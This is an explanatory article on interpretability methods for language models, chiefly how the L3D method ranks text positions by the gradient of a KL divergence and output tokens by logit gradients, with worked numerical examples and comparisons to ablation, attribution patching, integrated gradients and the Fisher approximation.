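# Ranking the tokens and output logits that a language model component affects, by KL divergence and gradient magnitude

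## The two rankings and how they are computed

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every small unit of text that could come next. Interpretability research tries to work out how the network arrives at these predictions. Much of this research describes one part of the network, or *component*, at a time, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in the space of the network's weights.

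A common way to describe what a model component does is to make two ranked lists. The first contains the places in a collection of texts where the component most affects the model's prediction. The second contains, for each of those places, the words or word fragments whose scores respond most when the component changes. For one component of a small model trained on children's stories, the top five places all come directly after the word "Thank", and "you" is at the top of the second list for each of them. A reader would guess from these lists that the component is involved in completing "Thank you".

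The example comes from Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, who introduced Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) in 2025. L3D finds directions in which a model's weights can move, and the researchers used the two lists to interpret what each direction does. They ranked tokens by a gradient of a KL divergence and output logits by the size of their gradients.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Before a model processes a text, a program cuts the text into *tokens*: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. The fixed stock of tokens that the model knows is its *vocabulary*, which often has tens of thousands of entries. At every token of the text the model computes one number for each entry of the vocabulary. This number, the *logit*, is a raw score and can be positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities:

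p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every entry u of the vocabulary.

Suppose a language model has only three options for the next token after "Lily and Ben look at each", and their logits are 4 for "other", 1 for "of" and 0 for "day" (the numbers are invented). Softmax gives "other" a probability of 0.936, "of" 0.047 and "day" 0.017. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

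The word "token" has a different meaning in each ranking. The first ranks *positions* in a text. In the L3D paper, the "most affected tokens" of a component are the positions after which the model's prediction is sensitive to that component, such as the word "each" in the sentence above. The second ranks *output tokens*, which are entries of the vocabulary that the model could predict next, such as "other". Each row of the published tables shows a snippet of text that ends with the word at an affected position, and beside it the five output tokens that respond most there.

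### Components, and two ways to disturb them

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a vector for each position, called the *residual stream*, and each layer in turn adds to it. A layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The individual units inside the MLP are called *neurons*. After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* converts the vector at each position into logits.

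Some components, such as heads and neurons, are part of the model's architecture, while others have to be found. A *learned feature* is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that an auxiliary network, usually a *sparse autoencoder*, has picked out because the direction is active on few texts. L3D's components, which it calls *subnetworks*, are directions in the model's parameters (the weights fixed by training) rather than sets of connected neurons. Each direction is a list of small changes, one for each weight, to make together in fixed proportion.

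How to interpret the first ranking depends on whether the component consists of activations or weights. An experimenter can change a neuron's value at a single position, but changing the weights alters the computation at every position, because the model applies the same weights throughout the text. A subnetwork may therefore affect the prediction after "each" by changing how the model processes "Lily" or "Ben" several tokens earlier. A high rank means that the prediction at that position depends on the subnetwork, though the relevant computation may have happened earlier in the sentence.

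Ablation and gradients both measure how much the output depends on a component. *Ablation* removes the component. The experimenter sets its contribution to zero, or replaces it with its average over many texts or a value sampled from another text, then runs the model again and compares the outputs. The *gradient* of a number with respect to the weights lists its derivative for each weight, which is the rate at which the number changes as that weight changes by a very small amount. The dot product of the gradient with a direction v (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is the rate at which the number changes as the weights move along v. Computing this rate doesn't require a second run with altered weights, but the rate is exact only for a vanishingly small step, and ablation makes a large change.

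Comparing two outputs calls for a measure of distance between probability distributions. The standard choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), with the sum running over the vocabulary.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the *nat*. If ablating a head lowers the logit of "other" from 4 to 1 in the example, the probabilities become 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. KL(old ‖ new) is then 0.60 nats, while KL(new ‖ old) is 0.94 nats. Because the measure is not symmetric, a complete description of a score must include the order of the arguments.

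### How L3D finds its subnetworks

L3D starts from a trained model with weights W₀ and a collection of texts. For a sample x, it computes the divergence D between the model's output f(x, W₀) and a *reference output* r, which is another distribution over the same vocabulary. It then computes the gradient ∇D of this divergence with respect to the weights. The gradient shows how a small change to each weight would move the model's output on x towards r or away from it.

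Such a gradient has one entry for each weight under study. In the story model, L3D was applied to only one attention block, but each gradient still has roughly 260,000 entries. The assumption behind L3D is that each gradient combines a few directions from a small set that recurs across gradients, and training tries to find that set.

Each subnetwork k has two vectors. Its input vector v_in measures how much of the subnetwork a given gradient contains, through the dot product v_in · ∇D. Its output vector v_out is the direction in parameter space itself. Given a batch of gradients, L3D computes one coefficient per subnetwork and sample, keeps the largest tenth of them and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds each gradient as a sum:

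∇D ≈ Σ (v_in · ∇D) · v_out, with the sum running over the subnetworks it kept.

Training adjusts both sets of vectors to minimize the squared error of this reconstruction. The design is like that of a sparse autoencoder, with gradients in place of activations.

L3D had 100 subnetworks for the story model, so a sample used ten of them on average. Some subnetworks were used much more often than others. Among the ten selected for display, the fraction of inputs on which a subnetwork survived the cut ranges from 0.023 for the "Thank" subnetwork to 0.411 for one whose top positions mostly end in phrases such as "in the park". A subnetwork that never survives the cut is called "dead" and is left out of the published lists.

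L3D also forces each subnetwork to be *low-rank*. A weight matrix in the attention block has about 250 rows and columns, and L3D builds each subnetwork's version of it from a 25 by 25 core, which two thin matrices expand to full size. This saves memory and reflects a guess that each piece of the model's computation uses only a low-dimensional part of each matrix. The L3D paper describes its choice of ranks as somewhat arbitrary. Training used 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each, with little tuning.

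This procedure does not involve the meaning of a text. Training produces a set of vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries, and looking at the entries does not help anyone understand the vectors, so a read-out is needed.

### The choice of reference output

The reference distribution for the KL divergence must differ from the model's own output on the same text for the gradient to be useful. The divergence of a distribution from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every component.

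L3D's inventors considered three other references. The first is the uniform distribution, which gives every vocabulary entry the same probability. It is simple and requires no choice of data, but it is poor at detecting many important changes. For example, if "he" and "she" are equally likely at some position, a subnetwork that shifts probability from one to the other leaves the distance from uniform unchanged to first order. The subnetwork would therefore score zero, even though it may be the part of the model that handles pronoun gender.

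The second reference is the mean of the model's outputs over many samples. This distribution at least reflects the texts. In children's stories, for example, it would favour full stops, "the" and "and". Each reference yields a single number per subnetwork and position, the rate at which the output moves toward or away from the reference. This number misses any change in the output that leaves its distance from the reference unchanged. Because the mean is still a fixed reference, it misses the same kinds of change every time.

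The third reference, which L3D uses, is the model's output on another randomly drawn sample. One reason given in the L3D paper is that a gradient measures the slope at a single point, so it can mislead where the surface bends sharply. The hope is that random references will average out these bends, which a single target like the mean would not do. Another reason is the paper's definition of a circuit as a sparsely active subnetwork "that can move outputs within the original output distribution". The gradient towards the output on another text describes how the model could move from one of its real predictions to another, whereas there may be no text for which the model predicts a uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary.

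The L3D paper raises the possibility that this definition is too restrictive, because it might exclude parts of the model that contribute similarly to every output and support more specific circuits.

A researcher studying a particular behaviour could also choose the references by hand. The L3D paper suggests replacing the random pairs with curated pairs of samples that differ only in that behaviour, so that the gradients carry information about it and little else. The paper describes this as a possible extension and reports no experiment with it.

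### The read-out, step by step

After the subnetworks are learned, the following procedure produces the two lists for a subnetwork. The figures are for the story model.

1. Draw texts that training did not use, from the same source. L3D's inventors took 10,000. Run the model with its trained weights W₀ and record its output f(x) at each position x.
2. Draw several reference outputs r from other samples. They took ten.
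3. For each position and each reference, compute the gradient ∇D(f(x), r) with respect to the weights.
4. Take the dot product with the subnetwork's input vector and drop the sign:
   I(x, r) = | v_in · ∇D(f(x), r) |
5. Average I(x, r) over the references. The result is the *impact score* of the subnetwork at position x.
6. Sort the positions by impact score and keep the highest. The published tables show five for each subnetwork.
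7. At each of these positions, move the weights along the subnetwork by an amount δ and compute how fast the output for each output token t changes at the start of the move:
   g(t) = d f(x, W₀ + δ · v_out)(t) / dδ, taken at δ = 0
8. Sort the output tokens by the absolute value of g(t), the *logit gradient*, and keep the highest. The tables show five.

Suppose that, in the same three-word vocabulary, the model's probabilities after "each" are 0.936 for "other", 0.047 for "of" and 0.017 for "day". A move along the subnetwork changes their logits at rates of 2.0, −0.5 and 0.1, respectively. For simplicity, v_in and v_out are the same vector. One reference comes from a text where "day" is the likely continuation, and its probabilities, in the same order, are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Another favours "of", with 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The KL divergences, with the model's output as the first argument,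 are 2.62 and 1.93 nats, and they grow at rates of 0.65 and 0.68 nats per unit of δ. The impact score at this position is the average of these two rates, 0.66. The output tokens are ranked by the absolute values of their logits' rates of change, which gives the order "other", "of", "day".

Three details of the procedure affect how one reads the result.

Step 4 drops the sign before step 5 averages the values because a subnetwork may move the output towards one reference and away from another. If the signs were kept, these opposite effects would cancel, and an influential subnetwork could score near zero.

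Step 8 also drops a sign, so the second list shows which output tokens the subnetwork affects, but not whether a given step along the subnetwork makes each token more or less likely. In the example, "other" goes up and "of" goes down, but the list prints them one after the other without distinguishing them.

The impact score depends on v_in and the logit gradient depends on v_out, and L3D learns these two vectors separately. If they were identical, the impact score would be exactly the rate at which the divergence changes along the subnetwork. To the extent that they differ, the score measures a related quantity, which is how strongly L3D's reconstruction uses the subnetwork at that position. A position could in principle rank high because v_in responds to a pattern in the gradient that v_out only partly reproduces.

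The tables show ranks without scores, so the fifth position on a list may have nearly as much impact as the first or only a small fraction of it. The same is true of the fifth output token. L3D does scale its directions to unit length, so a step of a given δ is the same size for each subnetwork.

Computing the lists takes little compute compared with ablation, which needs 100 further runs of the model on each text to test 100 components. One gradient for a position and a reference is enough for all 100 subnetworks, since each then needs only its own dot product. In step 7, a single forward calculation (a Jacobian-vector product) gives the derivatives for the whole vocabulary.

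### What the published description leaves open

The formulas show that the impact score is the rate at which the divergence between f(x) and r changes, which differs from one subnetwork to another. A position can therefore be far from all its references and still have an impact score of zero. The caption of the table of subnetworks describes the positions as the most affected "in terms of their KL-divergence compared to several reference outputs". Taken literally, this would be a ranking by the divergence itself, which would produce the same list for every subnetwork because the divergence depends only on the model and the reference. In the example above, it is 2.62 nats for the first reference whether the subnetwork changes the logits a great deal or not at all.

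The written description of L3D does not determine which direction of the KL divergence its scores use, though the code is public. The formulas put the model's output first and the reference second, as D(f(x), r), which suggests KL(f(x) ‖ r). But D is defined only as a divergence between two vectors, with KL as the typical choice for models that output probabilities. The order of arguments in a formula is also weak evidence of the direction a program computes. The KL function in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, takes the model's log-probabilities first and the target second, but computes KL(target ‖ model).

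The two conventions can rank positions differently because switching between them doesn't multiply every value by the same factor. With the reference first, the two rates in the example become 1.75 and 2.04 instead of 0.65 and 0.68, so one is 2.7 times as large and the other 3.0 times.

The other open point is what step 7 differentiates. The symbol f stands for the model's output, and L3D's inventors justify their use of KL by the fact that the model outputs probabilities. The heading of the table nonetheless reads "Top Logits", and the caption speaks of logits with the highest absolute gradients. Logits, probabilities and the logarithms of probabilities would each give a different ranking:

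- The derivative of a *probability* contains the probability itself as a factor. An output token that the model considers all but impossible can hardly move, and would almost never reach the top five ahead of ordinary words.
- The derivative of a *log-probability* shrinks to nothing as the probability approaches one. An output token of which the model is nearly certain would come last.
- The derivative of a *logit* is subject to neither effect.

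The published lists fit only the last of these. A model of children's stories must be nearly certain of what follows "Thank", yet "you" ranks first there, which rules out log-probabilities. Fragments such as "ptions" and "opes" come right after it, though they can have almost no probability in that position, which is strong evidence against probabilities. The inference is indirect, but it agrees with the caption, and it is reasonable to read the second list as a ranking by logit gradients.

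### The same two lists for heads, neurons and learned features

Researchers drew up lists of this kind for other components before L3D, usually with different scores. The table sets out the common versions.

| Component | Positions, by ablation | Positions, by gradient | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | KL divergence between the outputs with and without the head | Slope of a chosen output measure along the change in the head's output | Change in each logit after ablation, or the head's output times the unembedding |
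| Neuron | KL divergence after fixing the neuron at zero or at its average | Slope with respect to the neuron's activation, times the change in activation | Change in each logit after ablation, or the neuron's output weights times the unembedding |
| Learned feature | KL divergence after subtracting the feature's contribution | Slope along the feature's direction, times the change in its strength | Output tokens that the feature's direction raises or lowers most |
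| L3D subnetwork | Not part of the method | Impact score | Logit gradient |

The ablation column measures distance from the model's own unablated output. The slope of this distance is zero at the start, but an ablation is a large step, so the distance after it is generally above zero. The zero slope makes the same reference unusable for the gradient column, as it does for L3D, so researchers have to differentiate another quantity: the probability of the correct answer, the difference between two logits, or the distance from some other output. The two columns therefore often differ in the quantity they measure as well as in the size of the step, and a disagreement between them need not mean that the gradient is a bad approximation.

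Many published lists for neurons and learned features rank positions by how strongly the component is *active* rather than by its effect on the output. This ranking is easy to compute because one run of the model gives every activation. But a feature can be highly active at a position where later layers do not use it, and that position would rank at the top despite the feature having little effect on the output there.

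The entries in the last column rank output tokens by either direct or total effect. Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding gives its *direct* effect, which is what it adds to each logit through the residual stream without passing through later layers. A learned feature has a fixed direction, so this product is the same for every text. It is usually shown as two lists, one of tokens whose logits the feature raises and one of tokens whose logits it lowers, which keeps the sign that L3D's tables drop. Ablation and L3D's logit gradient capture the *total* effect, which includes the effect through later layers. The total effect varies with the text, so L3D's second list has a separate row for each position.

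An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, works through the direct version in a one-layer model. The logit of each output token is the sum of contributions from three paths. One path comes directly from the current input token, one goes through attention and one goes through the MLP. Multiplying each path's effect on the residual stream by the unembedding gives a ranking of the vocabulary for that path. In the article's example, the correct output token is "E", but the direct path ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks another incorrect token first. "E" ranks first only when the three contributions are added together. Even when the decomposition is exact, therefore, a component's top-ranked output token may be one that the full model does not predict.

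L3D's entry in the ablation column is empty because L3D does not define what the model would be without a given subnetwork. Ablating a component means subtracting it, so the component has to be an identifiable part of the model. Some methods for decomposing weights meet this requirement. In the ablation-based methods that Goodfire, an interpretability research company, describes in its work on language model parameters, the components must add up to the network's actual weights. As few of them as possible should be necessary on any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged. L3D's subnetworks do not have to add up to the weights. They are directions in which the weights could move, chosen because they reconstruct gradients well, and the method does not specify how much of each direction the current weights already contain. An experimenter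 can still move the weights along a subnetwork and observe how the output changes.

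## What the scores measure mathematically

Both rankings start from a vector u of logit gradients. Each entry u(t) is the rate at which the logit of output token t changes when a component moves by a small amount δ. The ranking of output tokens sorts the entries of u by absolute value. The ranking of positions reduces u to one number per position, using the model's probabilities and a reference output. For an L3D subnetwork, this description of the impact score is exact when the input and output vectors are the same.

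Suppose that the model's possible next tokens at one position in a children's story are "Ben", "Tom", "she" and the word fragment "izing", with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −8. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 and 0.00003. Moving some component changes the four logits at rates u = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 3.0). These numbers are invented, but "izing" comes from the lists that Chrisman and colleagues published, where it ranks second, behind "head", for the text "Ben shook his".

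### From logit gradients to probabilities

The logarithm of a softmax probability is the token's own logit minus a term that all tokens share: ln p(t) = z(t) − ln Σ exp(z(s)). Differentiating this along the component gives two rates:

rate of ln p(t) = u(t) − m, where m = Σ p(s) · u(s)

rate of p(t) = p(t) · (u(t) − m)

Here m is the average logit gradient, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the example it is 0.268. A token gains probability if its logit rises faster than this average, and the gain is proportional to the probability it already has.

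The logit gradient of "izing" is six times that of "Ben", but the probability of "Ben" rises nearly 1,900 times as fast, by 0.154 per unit of δ compared with 0.00008 for "izing". The probability of "Tom" falls by 0.139 per unit of δ, and that of "she" falls by 0.015. The component mainly moves probability from one boy's name, "Tom", to another, "Ben". This is hard to see in a list ranked by logit gradient, which puts "izing" first.

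The large logit gradient would matter for a large step. If the logits kept changing at the same rates, "izing" would reach the same logit as "Ben" at δ = 4, where each would have a probability of 0.49. A real model's logits may not change linearly over such a distance.

### Adding a constant to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a component that raises all of them equally doesn't change the model's predictions. In the formulas above, adding a constant to every entry of u adds the same constant to m, so u(t) − m doesn't change. The ranking by absolute value does change. For example, subtracting 3 from each entry turns u into (−2.5, −3.3, −2.9, 0), and the order becomes "Tom", "she", "Ben", "izing". The token that ranked first now ranks last, although the effect on the model's predictions is the same.

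Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this point about image classifiers, where researchers use the gradient of a class's logit to find the pixels that matter for that class. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can change these gradients without changing the probabilities or the training loss. They concluded that individual logits and logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". The same algebra applies to gradients with respect to weights.

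*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates an alteration to an image classifier that makes all its logits depend strongly on the units at one corner of a late layer. The probabilities do not change, but the heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions behind a class score, can change radically. Training does not prevent this, because the loss is at the same minimum for both networks.

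Both results show only what can happen. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that in ordinary trained classifiers, logit gradients are highly structured and tend to highlight sensible parts of the image. They argue that this is because the logits also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. Gradients became more structured when they trained networks to bring this implicit model closer to the real data, and less structured when they pushed it further away. If they are right, logit gradients carry information, but some of it is about this implicit model rather than the classifier's predictions.

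L3D ranks tokens in a single list by absolute value, so adding the same constant to every token's value can change their order. Sorting by signed value gives the order "izing", "Ben", "she", "Tom" whatever constant is added. For learned features, researchers usually print separate lists of raised and lowered tokens, which also keep their order, although the constant can move tokens from one list to the other.

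### Other ways to rank the output tokens

Several simple changes to the score remove the dependence on a constant. The table applies three of them to the example.

| Output token | Probability | Logit gradient | Centred logit gradient | Log-probability gradient | Probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.665 | 0.5 | −0.325 | 0.232 | 0.154 |
| Tom | 0.245 | −0.3 | −1.125 | −0.568 | −0.139 |
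| she | 0.090 | 0.1 | −0.725 | −0.168 | −0.015 |
| izing | 0.00003 | 3.0 | 2.175 | 2.732 | 0.00008 |

Centring subtracts the unweighted average of u over the vocabulary, here 0.825. A common shift no longer affects the result, but "izing" stays first and "Ben", whose probability changes most, drops to last. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all have negligible probability at any given position, so they determine the average, and a centred gradient mainly compares each token with them.

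The log-probability gradient instead subtracts m, the average weighted by the model's token probabilities. This compares each token mainly with the likely ones, but a rare token's probability can still double many times and remain small, and "izing" again ranks first.

Multiplying by the probability gives the last column, the only one of the three scores that ranks "izing" last. m has to be subtracted before this multiplication. Weighting the raw gradients, p(t) · u(t), would also rank "izing" lower, but subtracting 0.5 from all four logit gradients would then set the score of "Ben" to zero.

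*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) rewrites the probability gradient as a sum of comparisons between pairs of classes. In the notation used here, the rate for "Ben" is p(Ben) times the sum, over the other tokens s, of p(s) · (u(Ben) − u(s)). The comparison with "Tom" contributes 0.130 of the 0.154, "she" contributes 0.024, and "izing" subtracts 0.00005. The subtraction inside each comparison removes heatmap regions that support a rival class as much as the target class, and likewise removes a component's effects that all the plausible continuations share.

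When the model is almost certain of the next token, the probability gradients are all close to zero, so small numerical differences can determine their order. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, but suggests that logits may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. It also suggests log-probabilities as a third option. For a test that deletes pixels and measures the change in a logit, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead. Since each score leaves out some information, a table could show the probability and its signed rate of change beside each logit gradient.

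### The slope towards a reference output

The ranking of positions uses the rate at which a KL divergence changes. With the reference r first, the divergence is Σ r(t) · ln r(t) − Σ r(t) · ln p(t). Moving the component changes only the second sum, and each ln p(t) in it changes at the rate u(t) − m. This gives:

rate of KL(r ‖ p) = m − Σ r(t) · u(t) = Σ (p(t) − r(t)) · u(t)

The slope is thus the average logit gradient under the model's prediction minus the average under the reference. With the model's output first, the probabilities change as well as their logarithms. The rates of the probabilities add up to zero, which removes one term and leaves:

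rate of KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(t) · (u(t) − m) · ln( p(t) / r(t) )

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives equivalent formulas for distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger model's predictions. In those formulas, the larger model's prediction replaces r.

A constant added to u cancels out of both expressions, so common shifts don't affect the impact score, even though it depends on the same logit gradients as the list of output tokens.

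The rate of KL(r ‖ p) depends heavily on the reference r. If r gives "Ben", "Tom", "she" and "izing" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the average of u under r is 0.39. The rate is then 0.268 − 0.39 = −0.12, so the component moves the prediction towards the reference. If r instead gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the average is only 0.02 and the rate is +0.25, so the same movement of the component takes the prediction away from the reference.

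In the first case, "izing" determines the sign because it contributes −0.30 to the sum, while the other three tokens together contribute +0.18. A token to which the model gives almost no probability at this position can therefore dominate KL(r ‖ p), as long as the reference gives it some probability. In KL(p ‖ r), the factor p(t) makes the influence of "izing" negligible. The rate of KL(p ‖ r) for the first reference is +0.20, so the two conventions give opposite answers about whether the component brings the outputs closer together.

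The second reference causes a different problem, because KL(p ‖ r) is infinite if r is exactly zero where p is not. A softmax never produces an exact zero, and replacing the zero with one in a million gives a rate of +0.23.

The formula for KL(r ‖ p) also suggests why word fragments acquire large logit gradients. The usual training loss is this divergence when r puts all its probability on the token that actually came next. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit is then that token's probability under p, which is 0.00003 for "izing". Training exerts almost no pressure on a logit in that range, so a component can learn to move it strongly as a side effect of something else. This explanation is consistent with the formula, but the formula does not establish it for any particular component.

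### Averaging over several references

L3D takes the absolute value of each slope before averaging over references. For the two references in the example, this gives (0.12 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.185. Averaging first and dropping the sign afterwards would give 0.063, about a third as much.

Averaging the signed slopes would also defeat the purpose of choosing random references. The slope of KL(r ‖ p) is linear in r, so the average of the slopes towards several references equals the slope towards their mean. In the example the mean is (0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.05), and the slope towards it is again 0.063. Keeping the signs would therefore give the same result as averaging the sampled real outputs into one reference, which L3D's inventors decided against. The same happens for KL(p ‖ r), but with a geometric mean, because that slope is linear in the logarithm of r.

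Chrisman and colleagues report that the uniform, mean and random references all seemed to produce reasonable results on toy models in early prototypes, though they did not test this rigorously. The toy models output ordinary numbers and used squared error instead of KL divergence, so this is weak evidence about references for a language model, where a token with negligible probability can reverse the sign of a slope.

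Taking absolute values also discards the direction of each change. A high average can come from a component that moves the prediction closer to all the references or farther from all of them, or from one that moves it closer to half and farther from the others. Reporting the signed average beside the score would separate these cases.

### Positions that can rank high for any component

The slope of KL(r ‖ p) is a product of two things: the logit gradients, which belong to the component, and the gap p − r, which does not. Its absolute value can be at most

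½ Σ |p(t) − r(t)| × (largest u − smallest u)

The first factor ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no output tokens. Every component's score is therefore small at a position where the prediction resembles most references. When the prediction is unlike all of them, any component can score high, and a modest spread in the logit gradients may be enough.

When the model is nearly certain of a token, the average absolute slope of KL(r ‖ p) can be large even though a small movement of the component has almost no effect on the prediction. A random reference rarely favours the same token, so the gap between the two distributions is usually large. Suppose the logit of "Ben" is 10 instead of 2 and everything else, including u, stays the same. The probability of "Ben" is now 0.9998. The gaps to the two references grow from 0.71 and 0.37 to 0.90 and 0.70, and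 the average absolute slope rises from 0.185 to 0.29. But the probability of "Ben" now changes at a rate of only 0.0001 as the component moves, compared with 0.154 before.

The other convention orders the two positions the opposite way. Because KL(p ‖ r) weights each term by the rate at which a probability changes, its average absolute slope falls from 0.22 to 0.001 when "Ben" becomes nearly certain. (For the second reference, one in a million again replaces the zero.)

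The top positions in L3D's tables hint that the scores use KL(r ‖ p), the direction computed by PyTorch's function. For several of the published subnetworks, they include positions where a model of children's stories should predict the next token with near certainty, such as "Thank", "Once upon" and "look at each". Scores based on KL(p ‖ r) would be very small at such positions, while KL(r ‖ p) favours them. This is weak evidence, because a subnetwork that specialises in one fixed phrase may score highest on that phrase in either direction.

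Dividing each score by the length of the whole gradient at that position would remove much of the shared factor. The result would measure the component's share of the gradient instead of the steepness of the slope. L3D's read-out skips this division, so a position that ranks high for many different components may do so more because of the references than because of any one component.

### The model's own output as the reference

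The two formulas confirm that every component has a slope of zero when r is the model's own output, p. Every difference p(t) − r(t) is then zero in the formula for KL(r ‖ p), and every logarithm is zero in the formula for KL(p ‖ r).

Syed, Rager and Conmy ran into this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), when they looked for the connections between model components that matter for a task. *Activation patching* tests a connection by replacing its activation with the value from another run. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of that replacement from a gradient, so it doesn't need a separate run for each connection. Earlier work had recommended measuring the effect of activation patching by the KL divergence from the unpatched output, but the gradient of this divergence at the unpatched run is zero for every connection.

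Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating a measure designed for the task, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. In the four-token example, the difference between "Ben" and "Tom" changes at a rate of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and a constant added to u cancels out. Someone must decide beforehand which answers to compare, so the method suits a known task better than an open search through a collection of stories. They then take absolute values and average over pairs of texts, as L3D does.

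*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) keeps the KL divergence but takes its gradient at different inputs. Its method uses *integrated gradients*. It takes an original text, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", and blends their numerical representations in several proportions. It then averages the gradients computed for each blend and multiplies the average by the difference between the component's activations on the two texts. The model's output on a blended input differs from its output on the original text, so the divergence has a nonzero gradient.

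They found that five steps were enough in practice. One of the five points in their formula is the original text, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, so only the other four contribute to the score.

The same idea applies to a single component. In the example, moving from δ = 0 to δ = 1 produces a divergence KL(old ‖ new) of 0.052 nats if the logits change at constant rates. The slopes of this divergence at δ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are 0, 0.023, 0.044, 0.064 and 0.082. Their average, 0.042, is about a fifth too low because the five points include the flat start but not the steep end. Using more points would reduce the error.

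The number of integration steps can affect a study's result as well as its precision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses integrated gradients on an *adapter*, a set of extra weights attached to a trained model, and measures the KL divergence from the output with the adapter at full strength. The study compared how similar different attributions were. The difference in similarity was 0.06 with one step (with an interval that included zero), 0.10 with three, 0.31 with four, and 0.26 with seven, the number used in the main analysis.

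### The Fisher approximation

A function that is flat at its minimum can still curve upwards at different rates in different directions. For the divergence from the model's own output, this curvature has a simple form. If the logits change at constant rates, then

KL(old ‖ new) = ln( Σ p(t) · exp(δ · u(t)) ) − δ · m

Expanding the logarithm in powers of δ produces δ · m, which cancels, then half of δ² times the variance of u, then terms in δ³ and higher powers. For a small step this leaves:

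KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ · δ² · Var_p(u), where Var_p(u) = Σ p(t) · (u(t) − m)²

The variance measures how unevenly the component moves the logits, with each output token weighted by its probability. It is zero if all the logits change by the same amount. KL(new ‖ old) has the same leading term, so the order of the arguments makes little difference for small steps.

This curvature is the *Fisher information*. For the logits it is the matrix diag(p) − p·pᵀ, which has p(t) · (1 − p(t)) on the diagonal and −p(t) · p(s) elsewhere. Multiplying it by u on both sides gives the variance. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same form for a small change to a model's hidden state, using a matrix of derivatives to convert that change into logit changes. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this form to limit the side effects of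 *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. They point out that two vectors of equal length can disturb the predictions to very different degrees, and that half the variance of the logit changes captures this difference.

In the example, the variance is 0.118. "Tom" contributes 67 per cent of it, "Ben" 30 per cent and "she" 2 per cent. The token "izing" contributes only 0.2 per cent, even though its logit gradient is 3.0.

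The approximation gets worse as the step grows:

| Step δ | KL(old ‖ new), in nats | ½ · δ² · Var_p(u), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00058 | 0.00059 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The approximation is slightly too high at first and too low by the time δ reaches 4, where "izing" has become as likely as "Ben". Entesari and colleagues note that for KL(new ‖ old), the approximation can also be higher or lower than the divergence. They prove that both quantities stay below half the sum of the squared logit changes. This bound doesn't depend on the tokens' probabilities, so it is very loose here. At δ = 1 it is 4.7 nats, nearly all from "izing".

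The error can be very large when the model is almost certain. With the logit of "Ben" at 10, the variance drops from 0.118 to 0.00009. A step of δ = −11.25 would make "Tom" as likely as "Ben", a change of 0.69 nats, but the approximation gives 0.005. A component may therefore be essential to maintaining a confident prediction and still have a negligible Fisher score there.

A real model's logits also change nonlinearly as the component changes. This nonlinearity does not affect the δ² term, because the divergence has zero gradient with respect to the logits at δ = 0. Other output measures do not have this zero gradient, so the nonlinearity does affect their δ² term. For those measures, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) obtains the main correction to a gradient estimate from one extra calculation with second derivatives.

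The variance is closely related to L3D's impact score. If a reference r puts all its probability on a single output token t, KL(r ‖ p) changes at the rate m − u(t). When t is drawn from the model's own prediction p, these rates average to zero and their squares average to exactly Var_p(u). L3D instead draws its references from the model's predictions on other texts and averages the absolute values of the rates. The Fisher score therefore measures how much a small movement changes the current prediction among continuations that are already plausible, while the impact score measures movement towards or away from the model's predictions on other texts.

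A researcher could avoid choosing references by ranking positions by Var_p(u). With many components, this would take more compute, because each component needs its own vector u at every position, whereas L3D uses one gradient per position and reference for all its subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues mention an earlier method by Matena and Raffel that decomposes the Fisher information of individual samples instead of the gradients that L3D uses.

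### Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher approximation to rank the earlier tokens in a text by how much they influence the model's next prediction. It applies the approximation to a small change in the vector that represents an input token, rather than to a change in a component inside the model. The tokens can't be ranked by the first-order change in the whole predicted distribution because, for the reason given above, that change is "identically zero" for every token.

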